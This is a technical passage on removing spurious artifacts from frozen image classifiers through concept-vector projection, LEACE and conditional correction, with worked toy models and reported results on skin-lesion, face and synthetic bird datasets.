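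Projection followed the same pattern. At layer 4 of VGG16, removing the laptop lid reduced the importance of the lid's outline, while at layer 10 it also affected the picture printed on the lid. The CAV for the mannequin heads, by contrast, picked up the stole along with the head at layer 4, but almost nothing except the head at layer 10. Colour in digits, a very simple artifact, was easiest to isolate in the input itself.

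Choosing a different layer cannot make up for a badly chosen set of examples. Some ImageNet photographs of stoles have rounded corners, and all of these show the same person in the same blue stole, so a CAV fitted to them represented both the corners and the stole. Projection at layer 4 mostly removed the corners, but at layer 10 it mostly removed the blue stole, which the network is supposed to recognise.

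The practical approach is to fit the direction at several layers and compare the results. If matched pairs are available, cosine similarity on held-out pairs is a better criterion than how well a classifier separates the two sets, because the filter CAVs separated the sets well but pointed in the wrong direction. Without pairs, the heatmaps are the main evidence.

### How a badly fitted direction reverses the reliance

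The worst mistake in fitting the artifact direction comes from the correlation between the artifact and the label. In the small model, the classifier predicts the sign of c + s, and s agrees with the label in 95 percent of examples. Suppose a developer fits the artifact direction as the difference of means between all examples with s = +1 and all examples with s = −1.

The two sets differ by 2 in s. They also differ in c, because most examples in the first set are moles and most in the second are melanomas. In the first set c averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, and in the second it averages −0.9. The difference of means is (1.8, 2), which points in the direction (0.9, 1). The true artifact direction is (0, 1), because changing the artifact changes only s.

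Projecting out (0.9, 1) with a reference value of 0 turns the activations (c, s) into

((c − 0.9s) / 1.81, −0.9 × (c − 0.9s) / 1.81).

The classifier adds these two numbers to get a small positive multiple of c − 0.9s, so the corrected model predicts the sign of c − 0.9s, and a plaster now counts as evidence for melanoma. In aligned examples, the mean score is 0.1 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, which gives 54.0 percent accuracy. In conflicting examples, it is 1.9 standard deviations on the correct side, which gives 97.1 percent. The original model's accuracy was 97.7 percent on aligned examples and 50.0 percent on conflicting ones.

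This removal would look successful on some tests, though testing aligned examples separately would reveal the error. When half the test examples are aligned, the reversed model scores 75.6 percent, slightly above the original's 73.9. On conflicting examples alone, it scores 97.1 percent, well above the 84.1 that a correct removal would achieve, so a developer who measured only those examples would choose the reversed model over the correct one.

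Fitting the direction within one class avoids the error here. Among moles, c averages 1 with or without a plaster, so the difference of means is (0, 2) and the direction is right. This is also the only natural option for the ISIC plasters, since no melanoma in the collection has one. However, the direction may not transfer to other classes. Anders and colleagues fitted their colour directions within single digit classes and found that the benefit of projection varied widely. They suggest that a direction fitted on one digit may not describe the same colour on other digits. For skin lesions, transfer matters most, because the images that most need correcting are melanomas and the direction would come entirely from moles.

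Pasting the artifact onto images of every class avoids both problems, provided that the pasted plasters affect the network as real ones do. Mixed classes may also help explain why the dataset directions in the table were so poor. Bareeva and colleagues made their pairs from the classes associated with each artifact, but they do not say that they restricted the artifact-free examples from the dataset in the same way.

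A linear classifier would not have made this mistake. In the small model, s separates the two sets perfectly, so the classifier's weight vector is (0, 1), with no weight on c. If the layer contained only a noisy version of s, the classifier would also use c, because c would then be evidence that a plaster is present. The filter CAV can therefore pick up unrelated variation that helps with detection, while the pattern CAV picks up anything that differs on average between the two sets, including the diagnosis.

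### Projection, for one artifact or several

In matrix notation, the projection formula from the previous section is

h(a) = a − v v′(a − z),

where a stands for the activations, z is the reference point, and v′ is the artifact direction v written as a row. As before, it assumes that every other concept lies in perpendicular directions.

The projection goes into the network as an extra layer. If the next layer is linear, with weights w and bias b, changing its weights to w − (w·v)v and its bias to b + (w·v)(v·z) gives the same result without the extra layer. In the earlier example, v was (0.6, 0.8), the reference position v·z was 2, and projection moved (5, 5) to (2, 1). If the next layer adds the two activations, it outputs 3. Changing its weights from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12) and its bias from 0 to 2.8 gives the same output from (5, 5) without the projection.

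The reference point affects only the bias. Moving the reference position from 2 to 3 would raise the output by 1.4 for every image, which shifts the decision boundary without tilting it. A poor choice of z can therefore favour one class even when v is exact.

The choice matters more when v isn't exact. Anders and colleagues take z from artifact-free images of the class that has the artifact. If v also carries some information about the class, projection moves every image to that class's typical position. Bareeva and colleagues observed this with their birds. They had put the green box on some class 0 birds and relabelled those images as class 1, so the network learned to associate the box with class 1. Clean class 1 birds also lay far along the box's direction. Because the reference came from clean class 0 birds, projection pushed the clean class 1 birds towards or across the boundary into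 class 0.

The skin photographs had a similar overlap. Images without a reflection also varied along the reflection direction, and those furthest along it showed pale skin or white patches, which may well matter for diagnosis.

For several artifacts at once, Bareeva and colleagues put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and use

h(a) = a − V (V′V)⁻¹ V′(a − z).

The reference z is now the average over images that contain none of the artifacts. The inverse in the middle of the formula corrects for overlap between the directions. Without it, removing one artifact can bring back another. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the reference is zero and an image is at (5, 5), projecting out the first direction gives (0, 5). Projecting out the second then gives (−2.4, 1.8), which is no longer zero along the first direction. The joint formula removes both directions,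 which leaves nothing in a layer with only two activations. Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, but each further artifact removed takes one more away from any core features that share it, and in the bird experiments removing ten artifacts did serious damage.

### Erasing until no linear classifier can find the artifact

Another group of methods comes from work on language models and fairness, where the aim is usually to hide an attribute such as gender. These methods remove whatever allows a linear classifier to detect the attribute.

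Iterative nullspace projection removes a concept in repeated steps. The developer trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, scales its weight vector w to length 1, and replaces every a by a − w w′a, so that this classifier no longer works. A new classifier trained on the result may still detect the concept, in which case the developer repeats the step with the new weight vector. The procedure stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer.

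In the small model, this stopping rule removes the core feature as well as the spurious one. The first round finds (0, 1) and removes s, which is the ideal correction. But whether s is +1 or −1 can still be predicted from c in 80.7 percent of examples, because both follow the label. The second round therefore removes c, and the corrected model can only guess. Even when the procedure spares the core features, it can remove many dimensions without fully erasing its target. *LEACE* (2023) describes using it to remove 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still detect parts of speech better than by guessing the most common one.

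*LEACE* also proves a simple fact that makes the repetition unnecessary. No linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if the average activation is the same in every group, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the concept. The method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated, projects out the directions that covary with the concept, and undoes the rescaling:

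r(a) = a − W⁺ P W (a − μ).

Here W is the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, P is the projection onto the concept's directions after rescaling, and μ is the average activation. The method needed 17 dimensions for the parts of speech.

For a single yes-or-no artifact the formula simplifies to

r(a) = a − d × (w·(a − μ)) / (w·d),

where d is the difference of means and w is the weight vector of the best linear detector in the least-squares sense. The method therefore uses both kinds of CAV, measuring the artifact with the filter and subtracting it along the pattern. In the lighting example it subtracts the plaster and the first activation's own noise but keeps the lighting, whereas projection along the pattern would set the whole first activation to a constant. The two methods coincide when the activations already have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for the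 equivalent way of steering generative models.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear detectors on the examples used for fitting. Most networks have nonlinear layers after the edit, and these can still use an artifact that no linear classifier can find. Retraining can also restore some of the reliance on the artifact. In a test on short biographies, a classifier that predicted professions from activations with gender erased had a gap of 0.084 in true positive rate between women and men. Refitting the classifier on those activations raised the gap to 0.158.

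The guarantee also doesn't prevent reversed reliance. When least-squares concept erasure is fitted on all examples of the small model, it measures s correctly but subtracts it along (0.9, 1), which again leaves a classifier that predicts the sign of c − 0.9s. No other linear edit with the same guarantee could do better, because the guarantee requires zero covariance with s, and the only linear combinations of c and s with that property are multiples of c − 0.9s. This rules out c itself, which covaries with s because both follow the label.

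The same limit applies to two related methods, RLACE and SPLINCE. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes how RLACE searches for the edit by pitting a linear classifier trained to recover the concept against a projection trained to prevent its recovery. SPLINCE adds the requirement that the edit preserve the covariance between the activations and the label.

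| Removal, fitted on both classes of the small model | What the corrected model predicts | Aligned | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection along the difference of means | Sign of c − 0.9s | 54.0% | 97.1% |
| Projection along the classifier's weights | Sign of c | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Iterative nullspace projection, run to the end | Nothing, a guess | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Least-squares concept erasure | Sign of c − 0.9s | 54.0% | 97.1% |

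*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves the general version of this conflict. When the label and the concept are associated, any edit that hides the concept from linear classifiers both across all examples and among examples with the same label also destroys all linear information about the label. The paper proposes a variant that equalises the averages separately within each label, the counterpart of fitting a direction within one class. In the small model, this variant would leave c unchanged.

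They tested the idea on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and a chest tube as the concept to hide. The within-label variant ranked patients more accurately than ordinary erasure, recovering most of the accuracy that erasure had lost. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it hid the tube about as well as ordinary erasure did. They wanted to share activations without revealing private information, and they trained new classifiers on the edited activations, so the result does not show how a frozen classifier would behave. The variant also needs examples of every combination of label and concept. It can't be fitted to the ISIC plasters because the dataset has no melanomas with a plaster.

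### Switching off single units or learned features

The simplest intervention is to hold one activation at a constant value, a_j = z_j. This is projection with v pointing along a single axis. It needs no fitting, but it works only if the network represents the artifact in one unit and uses that unit for nothing else. Pahde and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks usually spread a concept over many units. In the example with the direction (0.6, 0.8), a plaster shifts an image by (3, 4). Holding the second unit constant would leave the shift of 3 in the first unit and remove everything else that the second unit represented.

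A sparse autoencoder offers a better set of candidates. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each coefficient f depends on the image, and most are zero for any one image. If f_k is active only when there is a plaster, the developer can subtract f_k × d_k and leave the rest of the activations unchanged, including any part the sum fails to reproduce. On images without a plaster, f_k is zero, so nothing changes, which is an advantage over plain projection. However, the dictionary may divide plasters among several features, for instance by colour, or combine them with something useful, so the developer has to check d_k against matched pairs, as with any other artifact direction.

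### Removing the artifact only when it is present

Projection changes the activations of every image, although only images with the artifact need it. Bareeva and colleagues propose applying it conditionally, a method they call R-ClArC. They test two versions of a rule r(x) that lists the artifacts to remove from image x. If the list is empty, the activations stay as they are. Otherwise, the network applies the joint projection for the listed artifacts.

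The first rule applies the correction only when the network predicts a class associated with the artifact. For plasters, it corrects only images that the original model classifies as moles, because a plaster can only have pushed the prediction towards that class. The rule needs no detector, but it still alters clean images of moles.

The second rule applies the correction only when a detector finds the artifact in the activations. The detector is a linear classifier, so it uses the filter CAV, which is well suited to detection, while the pattern CAV removes the artifact. On held-out examples, the detectors for the three skin artifacts were 91.8 to 100 percent accurate. Bareeva and colleagues also combine the two rules, applying the correction only when the class is associated with the artifact and the detector finds it.

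Even a good detector makes many false alarms when the artifact is rare. If ten of 1,000 photographs show a plaster, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time would find nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 other images. Correcting only the flagged images is far better than altering all 990 clean ones, but most of the corrections would still be unnecessary. When the detector misses an artifact, the original model's error goes uncorrected. In a test where every skin image had a reflection, unconditional projection gave VGG16 higher accuracy than any of the conditional rules.

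Conditional removal confines collateral damage to the images it corrects, but does not reduce the damage to those images. If the plaster's direction also contains the reddish tint of irritated skin, the correction removes the tint only for lesions with a plaster, so the plaster still influences the diagnosis. A reversed direction would likewise do its full harm on exactly the images that have a plaster.

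### Editing the image instead

The remaining option is to remove the artifact from the picture before the picture reaches the network. This avoids fitting a direction, and anyone can inspect the edited picture. It suits artifacts with a fixed position or a simple form, such as a border that can be cropped or a tint that can be reversed.

Anders and colleagues describe adding an artifact to an image as blending, where each new pixel is αx + (1 − α)z. Here x is the original pixel, z is the artifact's pixel and α is the share of the original that remains visible. If the artifact is partly transparent and both α and z are known, solving for x recovers the original pixel. If the artifact is opaque, as a plaster can be, α is 0 and the original pixel is lost, so an editor has to replace the plaster with invented skin. That patch can become a new artifact if it is unlike the network's training images.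 The edit also cannot restore any part of the lesion that the plaster covered.

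## When accuracy falls or stays level after removal

After adding a projection to a network, a developer will probably measure accuracy on the held-out test set first, and will often find it a little lower than before. Anders and colleagues point out that a successful removal can lower accuracy, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that has only disrupted the network. They were describing their companion method, which continues training, but the point also applies to projection.

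Accuracy can fall or stay level after removal for three reasons, all of which can occur in the same model. The model may now misclassify examples that it had got right only because of the spurious feature, such as moles that it recognised only by their plasters. This loss needs no repair. The projection may also have damaged core features, which requires a better direction or a narrower use of the projection. Finally, the removal may be incomplete, in which case the model still uses the artifact and its score may hardly change. Fixing this requires removal at another layer or a different method.

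### How much unearned credit there is to lose

A model can get an image right because of the spurious feature only if the image is aligned, so losing these correct answers cannot lower accuracy by more than the share of aligned images in the test set. If 3 percent of the test photographs show a mole with a plaster and accuracy falls by eight points, at least five of those points have another cause. The loss is usually far below this limit, because a model that has also learned core features gets most aligned images right without the spurious feature.

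In the coloured-digit experiment, about 2 percent of the test set with the original colouring was aligned, so losing the help of the colour could lower accuracy by at most two points. The networks' actual advantage from the colour was only about 0.02, so any visible fall on that test set would have meant that the removal had damaged the networks.

Anders and colleagues tested projection on these digits by removing the colour direction either at the input or after the first convolutional layer. They coloured none, half or all of the test digits and averaged the results over the ten classes. The corrected networks were more accurate than the originals on the coloured test sets, and the advantage grew with the share of coloured digits. Their accuracy still fell slightly as that share rose, so removal had not completely eliminated the effect of colour.

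The random directions mentioned earlier, which served as the control, lowered accuracy considerably at every level of colouring, so the improvement came from the fitted direction and not from projection in general. The drop is surprisingly large, however, because a coloured digit consists of more than two thousand numbers and a single random direction normally accounts for a tiny part of their variation. In Lu and Ji (2026), *Association Restoration Test*, amplifying activations along random directions in a layer of 2,048 numbers lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A developer who repeats the control should expect little change, and should check the length of the random vectors if accuracy collapses.

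On ImageNet, the score stayed level. Anders and colleagues tested a pretrained VGG16 on 100 classes, including the one with the artifact, after removing either the laptop lid or the mannequin heads at one of three depths in the network. They compared raw class scores, each divided by the largest absolute score for that image, because small changes are hard to see in the final probabilities of a network with 1,000 classes. On unaltered images, the average scores of the original and corrected networks never differed by more than 0.03.

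Few images across the 100 classes show a mannequin's head, so this was close to a test on artifact-free images. The fact that accuracy stayed level is evidence against serious collateral damage, but it doesn't show whether the artifact still influences the model.

### Poisoning with the vector that is then removed

To test that influence, Anders and colleagues needed the artifact in images of other classes. Many natural artifacts, such as the mannequin heads, have no fixed form to paste into every image, so the researchers poisoned the activations of every test image by mixing in the CAV. For mannequin heads at layer 4, this lowered the average score of the true class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. Projection then raised the true-class score to 0.87 and lowered the "stole" score to 0.11.

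They did the same with plasters in a VGG16 that classified 82.15 percent of held-out skin photographs correctly. The table gives average probabilities over the whole training set. The probability for "mole" starts at 0.51 because about half of the photographs show moles.

| Layer | State | True class | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unpoisoned original | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Input | Poisoned original | 0.38 | 0.00 |
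| Input | Poisoned, corrected | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 4 | Poisoned original | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 4 | Poisoned, corrected | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 10 | Poisoned original | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 10 | Poisoned, corrected | 0.96 | 0.52 |

The recovery from 0.30 to 0.96 looks impressive, but the design almost guarantees it, because projection cancels whatever anyone adds along the direction v. (Anders and colleagues blended activations and vector in equal parts, which also weakens the rest of the activations, so the cancellation in their experiments is not exact.)

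In the paper's results for the input layer, mixing in the direction lowered the probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.00. A plaster raises that probability, so the direction did not represent plasters. Projection still raised the probability of the true class from 0.38 to 0.83.

Anders and colleagues addressed this circularity with two more requirements. First, adding the vector must push predictions towards the class that has the artifact, which it did at layers 4 and 10 but not at the input. Passing this test establishes that the direction represents something specific to moles, but that could be the mole itself. Second, heatmaps of unaltered photographs with real plasters must therefore show that the direction responds to the plaster and that the corrected network relies on it less.

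At layer 10, the heatmaps highlighted the plasters, and the lesions became more important to the network's answer after projection. At layer 4, the direction responded partly to the lesion, and projection often made the lesion less important along with the plaster. Projection at layer 4 therefore seems to remove useful information about the lesion too, despite the nearly perfect recovery in the table. The reply is a good one, but for skin lesions it rests on three example photographs, all of moles, so it provides no direct evidence about melanomas, where the correction matters most.

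If poisoning only adds a multiple of v, the corrected network gives the same output for an image with or without the poisoning. The gap between 0.97 and 0.96 in the table is then still useful as a rough measure of how much the projection affects the network's output on ordinary photographs. At layers 4 and 10 the effect was very small, at least on images the network had trained on.

### When more errors than right answers flip

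Anders and colleagues also counted how many individual answers changed on the Adience collection of faces. They trained a VGG16 to classify faces as male or female, and it correctly classified 94.02 percent of the test images. Shirt collars were common among the men and rare among the women, and the network used them to identify men. They fitted a collar direction from hand-picked pictures of men and projected it out.

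| Layer | Men: errors corrected | Men: right answers lost | Women: errors corrected | Women: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

In every row, removal flipped a larger share of errors than of right answers, yet overall accuracy fell because the original network had nearly 16 right answers for every error. For accuracy to stay level, the share of errors corrected would have to be nearly 16 times the share of right answers lost. If the errors and the right answers both divide equally between men and women, removal at layer 10 corrects about three errors and spoils about six right answers per 1,000 faces. Removal at the input corrects seven and spoils 13.

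The input layer has the highest correction rates, although the direction fitted there did not represent collars. Adding that direction made the network less likely to output "male". Any disturbance will turn some wrong answers into right ones, especially where the network had low confidence, so a high correction rate is poor evidence that the intended feature was removed.

The cause of the fall at layer 10 is less clear. After poisoning and projection, the average probability of "female" was 0.60, compared with 0.49 originally. Anders and colleagues suggest that the network may have relied heavily on collars, so that removing them had a large effect, or that the direction may also have contained other features that occur with collars in pictures of men. The heatmaps somewhat support the second explanation, since projection also suppressed uncovered ears. Ears may themselves be an artifact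 in this collection, in which case some of the lost accuracy would still have come from a spurious feature.

The women's results are clearer evidence of collateral damage. The network treats a collar as evidence for "male", so a collar can't have helped it classify a woman correctly, although the absence of one may have. Yet the network lost correct answers at a higher rate for women than for men. In pictures of women, the direction responded to the outline of long hair as if it were a collar, and projection removed a pearl necklace. In one picture of a woman with a real collar, the collar became more important after projection. Anders and colleagues attribute this to fitting the direction only on men.

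### Collateral damage on skin lesions

Bareeva and colleagues measured collateral damage more directly by reporting accuracy on artifact-free images separately. They removed the directions for plasters, skin markings and reflections together, after the last convolutional layer, using pattern CAVs fitted from matched pairs. One test set contained artifact-free ISIC photographs, and another was poisoned by pasting a reflection onto every photograph. The last three columns of the table show conditional removal under each of the rules described earlier.

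| Network and test images | Original | Projection | If class predicted | If artifact detected | If both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, artifact-free | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| VGG16, artifact-free | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, artifact-free | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| ResNet18, poisoned | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
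| VGG16, poisoned | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, poisoned | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

Unconditional projection lowered the three networks' accuracy on artifact-free photographs by between 16 and 34 points. These photographs contain no artifact that could have helped the network, so the whole loss is collateral damage, except for any part that arose because the network had used the absence of an artifact as evidence. On photographs with natural artifacts, where losing the artifact's help would lower accuracy, ResNet18 stayed at 80.4 percent, VGG16 fell from 78.6 to 76.8 percent, and EfficientNet-B0 fell from 83.9 to 60.7 percent. Every percentage reported for these photographs is a multiple of 1/56, so there were probably only 56 of them, in which case VGG16 got just one fewer right.

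Bareeva and colleagues also report F1 scores, which help explain what happened to EfficientNet-B0. A class's F1 score combines the share of its images that the network identifies with the share of the network's predictions of that class that are correct. Averaging these scores over classes gives a rare cancer as much weight as the common mole. On artifact-free photographs, the network's average F1 fell from 82.0 to 8.5. A network that called every lesion a mole would have an accuracy equal to the share of moles, here 51.5 percent. Its F1 would be 68 for moles and zero for the other seven classes, giving an average of 8.5. The corrected network therefore appears to have called every lesion a mole, including every melanoma.

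The rise from 20.1 to 56.8 percent is the clearest success for unconditional projection in these experiments, but it is less impressive by the same standard, because always answering "mole" would have scored about 52 percent on the same images. The average F1 rose only from 17.7 to 24.3. Conditional removal based on the predicted class reached a lower accuracy, 47.7 percent, but a higher F1, 32.1, so it is preferable when the goal is to find the rarer diseases.

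Conditional removal kept accuracy on artifact-free photographs close to the original in most cases. On the poisoned photographs, the version based on the predicted class consistently beat the original models, but ResNet18 with the artifact detector alone scored 46.2 percent, below the original's 50.1. Bareeva and colleagues nonetheless conclude that conditional removal consistently beats the original models on these photographs.

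A three-dimensional example that Bareeva and colleagues built helps to explain how removing three directions from a layer with hundreds can do so much harm. Artifact-free examples of class 1 are centred on (0, 8, 0) and class 2 on (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur in class 1. One moves its centre to (1, 8, 8) and the other to (1, 1, 8), so the shifts are (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8), which differ by (0, 7, 0). Removing both artifacts therefore also gives every example the same second coordinate, on which the two classes originally differed by 7. With artifact-free class 1 as the reference, the centre of class 2 moves to about (5.8, 8, −0.7).

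The classes are still far apart on the first coordinate, so a new classifier could separate them easily. The trained network's boundary was fitted to the old positions, so the network assigned many class 2 examples to class 1. Low accuracy after a projection can therefore mean either that the projection removed information about the label or that the information remains in a form the frozen layers cannot use.

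Several differences in method might explain why Anders and colleagues found only a slight disturbance on ISIC. They removed one artifact instead of three, at earlier layers, and measured probabilities on training images. They also used filter CAVs, which in VGG16 pointed well away from the shift in activations that a plaster causes. Removing a direction along which the activations hardly vary is safe but may have little effect.

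### Corrected models that give every image the same answer

In some of the FunnyBirds experiments, the score on images with the artifact rose to 100 percent even though the removal had failed. In the two-class version, the networks had learned from the training labels to answer "class 1" whenever a green box appeared, but every test bird with a box belonged to class 0.

| Network | Without box, original | Without box, projection | With box, original | With box, projection |
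|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 12.1% | 100.0% |
| VGG16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The scores of ResNet18 and VGG16 on birds without a box add up to 100 percent, as they would if one network always predicted "class 0" and the other always predicted "class 1". Their F1 scores, 28.6 and 37.5, are also exactly what those constant predictions would give. ResNet18 classified every bird with a box correctly because it had stopped distinguishing between the birds.

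This also affects how to interpret conditional removal. The projected network predicted class 0 for every test bird, so projecting only after detecting a box amounts to predicting class 0 whenever there is a box. With this procedure, ResNet18 scored 97.6 percent without a box and 97.0 percent with one. The rule works for this test set because it contains no class 1 birds with a box. Testing a few class 1 birds with a box would have shown whether the network recognised the bird or followed the rule.

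Removing ten artifacts lowered accuracy even more. Bareeva and colleagues rendered birds of ten classes and placed up to ten specific background objects beside half of the class 0 birds. Projecting out all ten artifact directions lowered accuracy on artifact-free birds from 93.3 to 3.6 percent in ResNet18, from 91.8 to 4.6 percent in VGG16 and from 86.6 to 10.7 percent in EfficientNet-B0. Guessing would score about 10 percent. ResNet18's results are again consistent with the model giving the same answer for every image, this time class 0. In EfficientNet-B0, the direction for one background object had a cosine of 0.90 with the average direction of class 2 and −0.80 with that of class 4, so removing that direction also removed much of the information that distinguished those classes.

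When the objects were removed only after ResNet18 or VGG16 predicted class 0, accuracy stayed exactly at the original level, both with and without the objects. For ResNet18 this was inevitable, because the projection left every class 0 prediction as class 0. When accuracy stays exactly the same, a developer should count how many individual predictions changed.

Under the same condition, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on artifact-free birds fell only from 86.6 to 83.4 percent, but its accuracy on birds with the objects fell from 97.0 to 0.0. The network could have been relying on the objects to classify those birds, since classes 0 to 3 differed only in their beaks and the objects were an easier cue. The small loss on artifact-free birds suggests otherwise. The condition affects only birds that the network had assigned to class 0, so the correct answers lost there were all for class 0 birds without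 the objects, which the network had recognised by some other feature and no longer could. The same comparison on artifact-free images of the class that has the artifact can distinguish the loss of correct answers that depended on the artifact from damage to the network's use of other features.

### When the artifact keeps its influence

Removal was incomplete for EfficientNet-B0 with the green box. The network still classified 91.6 percent of the birds without a box correctly, so it kept most of its ability, but the box caused errors as often as before. In the heatmaps, the box's share of the total attribution fell from 37.0 to 24.8 percent, which on its own would have suggested progress.

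Attribution shares, whether large or small, are hard to interpret as measures of a feature's influence. On the poisoned skin photographs, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy and F1 scores after projection are consistent with a network that predicts "mole" for every image, so the reflection may have no effect on its predictions. Yet the reflection's attribution share fell only from 22.2 to 19.4 percent, which suggests that most of its influence remained. A more direct test is to compare the network's predictions for the same picture with and without the artifact.

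If the artifact is still active after removal, removing more directions until no detector can find it can damage what the model needs for its task. Bareeva and colleagues cite a warning about this from Kumar, Tan and Sharma's *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), which shows theoretically and empirically that iterative nullspace projection can remove task-relevant features along with spurious ones, as it did in the small model.

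Removal can also be incomplete if it happens too late in the network. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used pairs of images that were identical except for one cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image, ran the rest of the network, and measured how much of the cue's effect on the predicted class this undid. Replacing activations in early layers undid most of the effect. In deeper layers, the cue's influence had spread to other locations and the replacement no longer worked.

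Wang and Lu call this "evidence lock-in" and found it in 86 to 93 percent of the pairs, in both a convolutional network and a transformer. On average it began around 60 percent of the way through the network, but the depth varied considerably between images. In 83 to 91 percent of cases, the best layer for a correction came before lock-in. Correcting at that layer gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best correction after lock-in.

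The finding applies most directly to corrections confined to one region of the image, such as blanking the activations where the plaster is. Projection acts on the whole layer, so it can remove influence that has spread, if that influence still lies along the chosen direction.

Wang and Lu's results show that when the cue is edited out of the picture, the fall in accuracy on aligned images can overstate how much the model relied on the cue. On Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, removing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8 to 85.7 percent, but lowered average accuracy from 96.8 to 94.1 percent and accuracy on aligned images from 98.1 to 93.0 percent. Wang and Lu also trained a small module to fill in cue-free activations inside the frozen classifier, at a layer chosen for each image. This brought the predictions closer to the cue-free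 ones than editing the picture did, yet accuracy on aligned images fell only to 97.2 percent.

If the module worked as intended, only about one of the five points of lost accuracy had come from the spurious feature, and the rest was damage from the edit. The comparison is not conclusive, because the module was also trained on the class labels and may have added its own information about the class. The measure of remaining influence is also imprecise. By definition it should be 1 for an unedited network, but the paper reports 0.89 for the ordinary classifier on Waterbirds.

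An artifact can also stop affecting test predictions while the network remains able to use it. Lu and Ji tested for this in networks already corrected by various methods. Within each class, they fitted the direction that separates examples with different values of the spurious feature, such as land and water backgrounds. They then tripled each example's distance from its class average along that direction and classified the result with the network's own final layer. If that layer still responds to the spurious feature, examples whose feature conflicts with their class should be misclassified as the class that the feature usually accompanies.

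The spurious feature remained easy to read from the activations. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier identified the background within each class with 85.0 percent accuracy in the ordinary network and 84.6 percent, on average, in the corrected ones. Amplifying the feature brought back many errors with some methods but few with others. Networks retrained on balanced data lost two to three points of worst-group accuracy. A-SCRUB, an unlearning method, fell 45.8 points from 55.8 percent on pictures of dogs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds. On ISIC photographs to which Lu and Ji had added date stamps, a network with a retrained last layer lost 31.8 points.

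A loss of accuracy does not by itself show that an association has returned. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the average loss of accuracy shrank from 38.7 points to 1.9 as Lu and Ji removed more of the difference between the classes before fitting their directions. Much of the loss therefore came from moving examples along the direction that separates the labels. Counting the errors that the background predicts distinguishes a restored shortcut from general damage. On Waterbirds, amplifying the label direction lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points, slightly more than amplifying the association directions did. But it raised the share of conflicting examples misclassified in the way the background predicts by only 2.5 points, compared with 35.5 for the association directions.

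Lu and Ji audited retraining, last-layer retraining and unlearning methods, but not projection, so their figures apply to projection only by analogy. Their test would also have to change, because projection gives every image the same position along v and leaves nothing in that layer to amplify along v. A developer would have to fit new directions in a later layer, where any remaining trace of the plaster could still affect the model's answer.

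### Whether removing one artifact strengthens another

Networks often rely on several artifacts at once. Bareeva and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), as warning that retraining a network to remove one shortcut can make it rely more on others that nobody has labelled. A frozen network cannot learn to do this, but removing one artifact can still give another more influence over its answers.

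Suppose the small model has a second spurious feature, t, for a skin marking, and predicts the sign of c + s + t. If we remove the plaster feature, s, the model predicts the sign of c + t.

| Plaster (s) | Skin marking (t) | Original model | Plaster removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 84.1% | 97.7% |
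| Conflicting | Conflicting | 15.9% | 50.0% |

On images with aligned plasters, a misleading skin marking lowers accuracy by 16 points before removal and 48 points after, because the plaster had been offsetting part of the marking's effect. On images with conflicting plasters, the drop shrinks from 68 points to 48, because the plaster no longer adds to the marking's effect. Worst-group accuracy rises from 15.9 to 50.0 percent. The marking therefore gains the most influence on data like the original training set, where most plasters are aligned.

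There is little direct evidence from real networks that removing one artifact makes a model rely more on another. Anders and colleagues found that the rounded corners became more important when projection at layer 10 removed the blue stole instead of the corners. They caution that they had rescaled each heatmap by its largest value, which can distort such comparisons. Removing all known artifacts together would prevent the model from replacing one with another, but the ten background objects show how much accuracy can fall as a result.

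### Checks that tell the causes apart

The checks below compare the original and corrected models on the same images. Most need images grouped by label and by whether they contain the artifact. Pasting the artifact onto images of every class can supply missing groups. If two causes act together, the results will show a mixture of their patterns.

| Check | Lost credit only | Collateral damage | Incomplete removal |
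|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in overall accuracy, compared with the share of aligned images in the test set | No larger than the share | Can be larger than the share | Little or none |
| Accuracy on artifact-free images, class by class | Unchanged | Falls in at least one class | Unchanged |
| How often the model gives each answer on artifact-free images | Unchanged | One class may take over | Unchanged |
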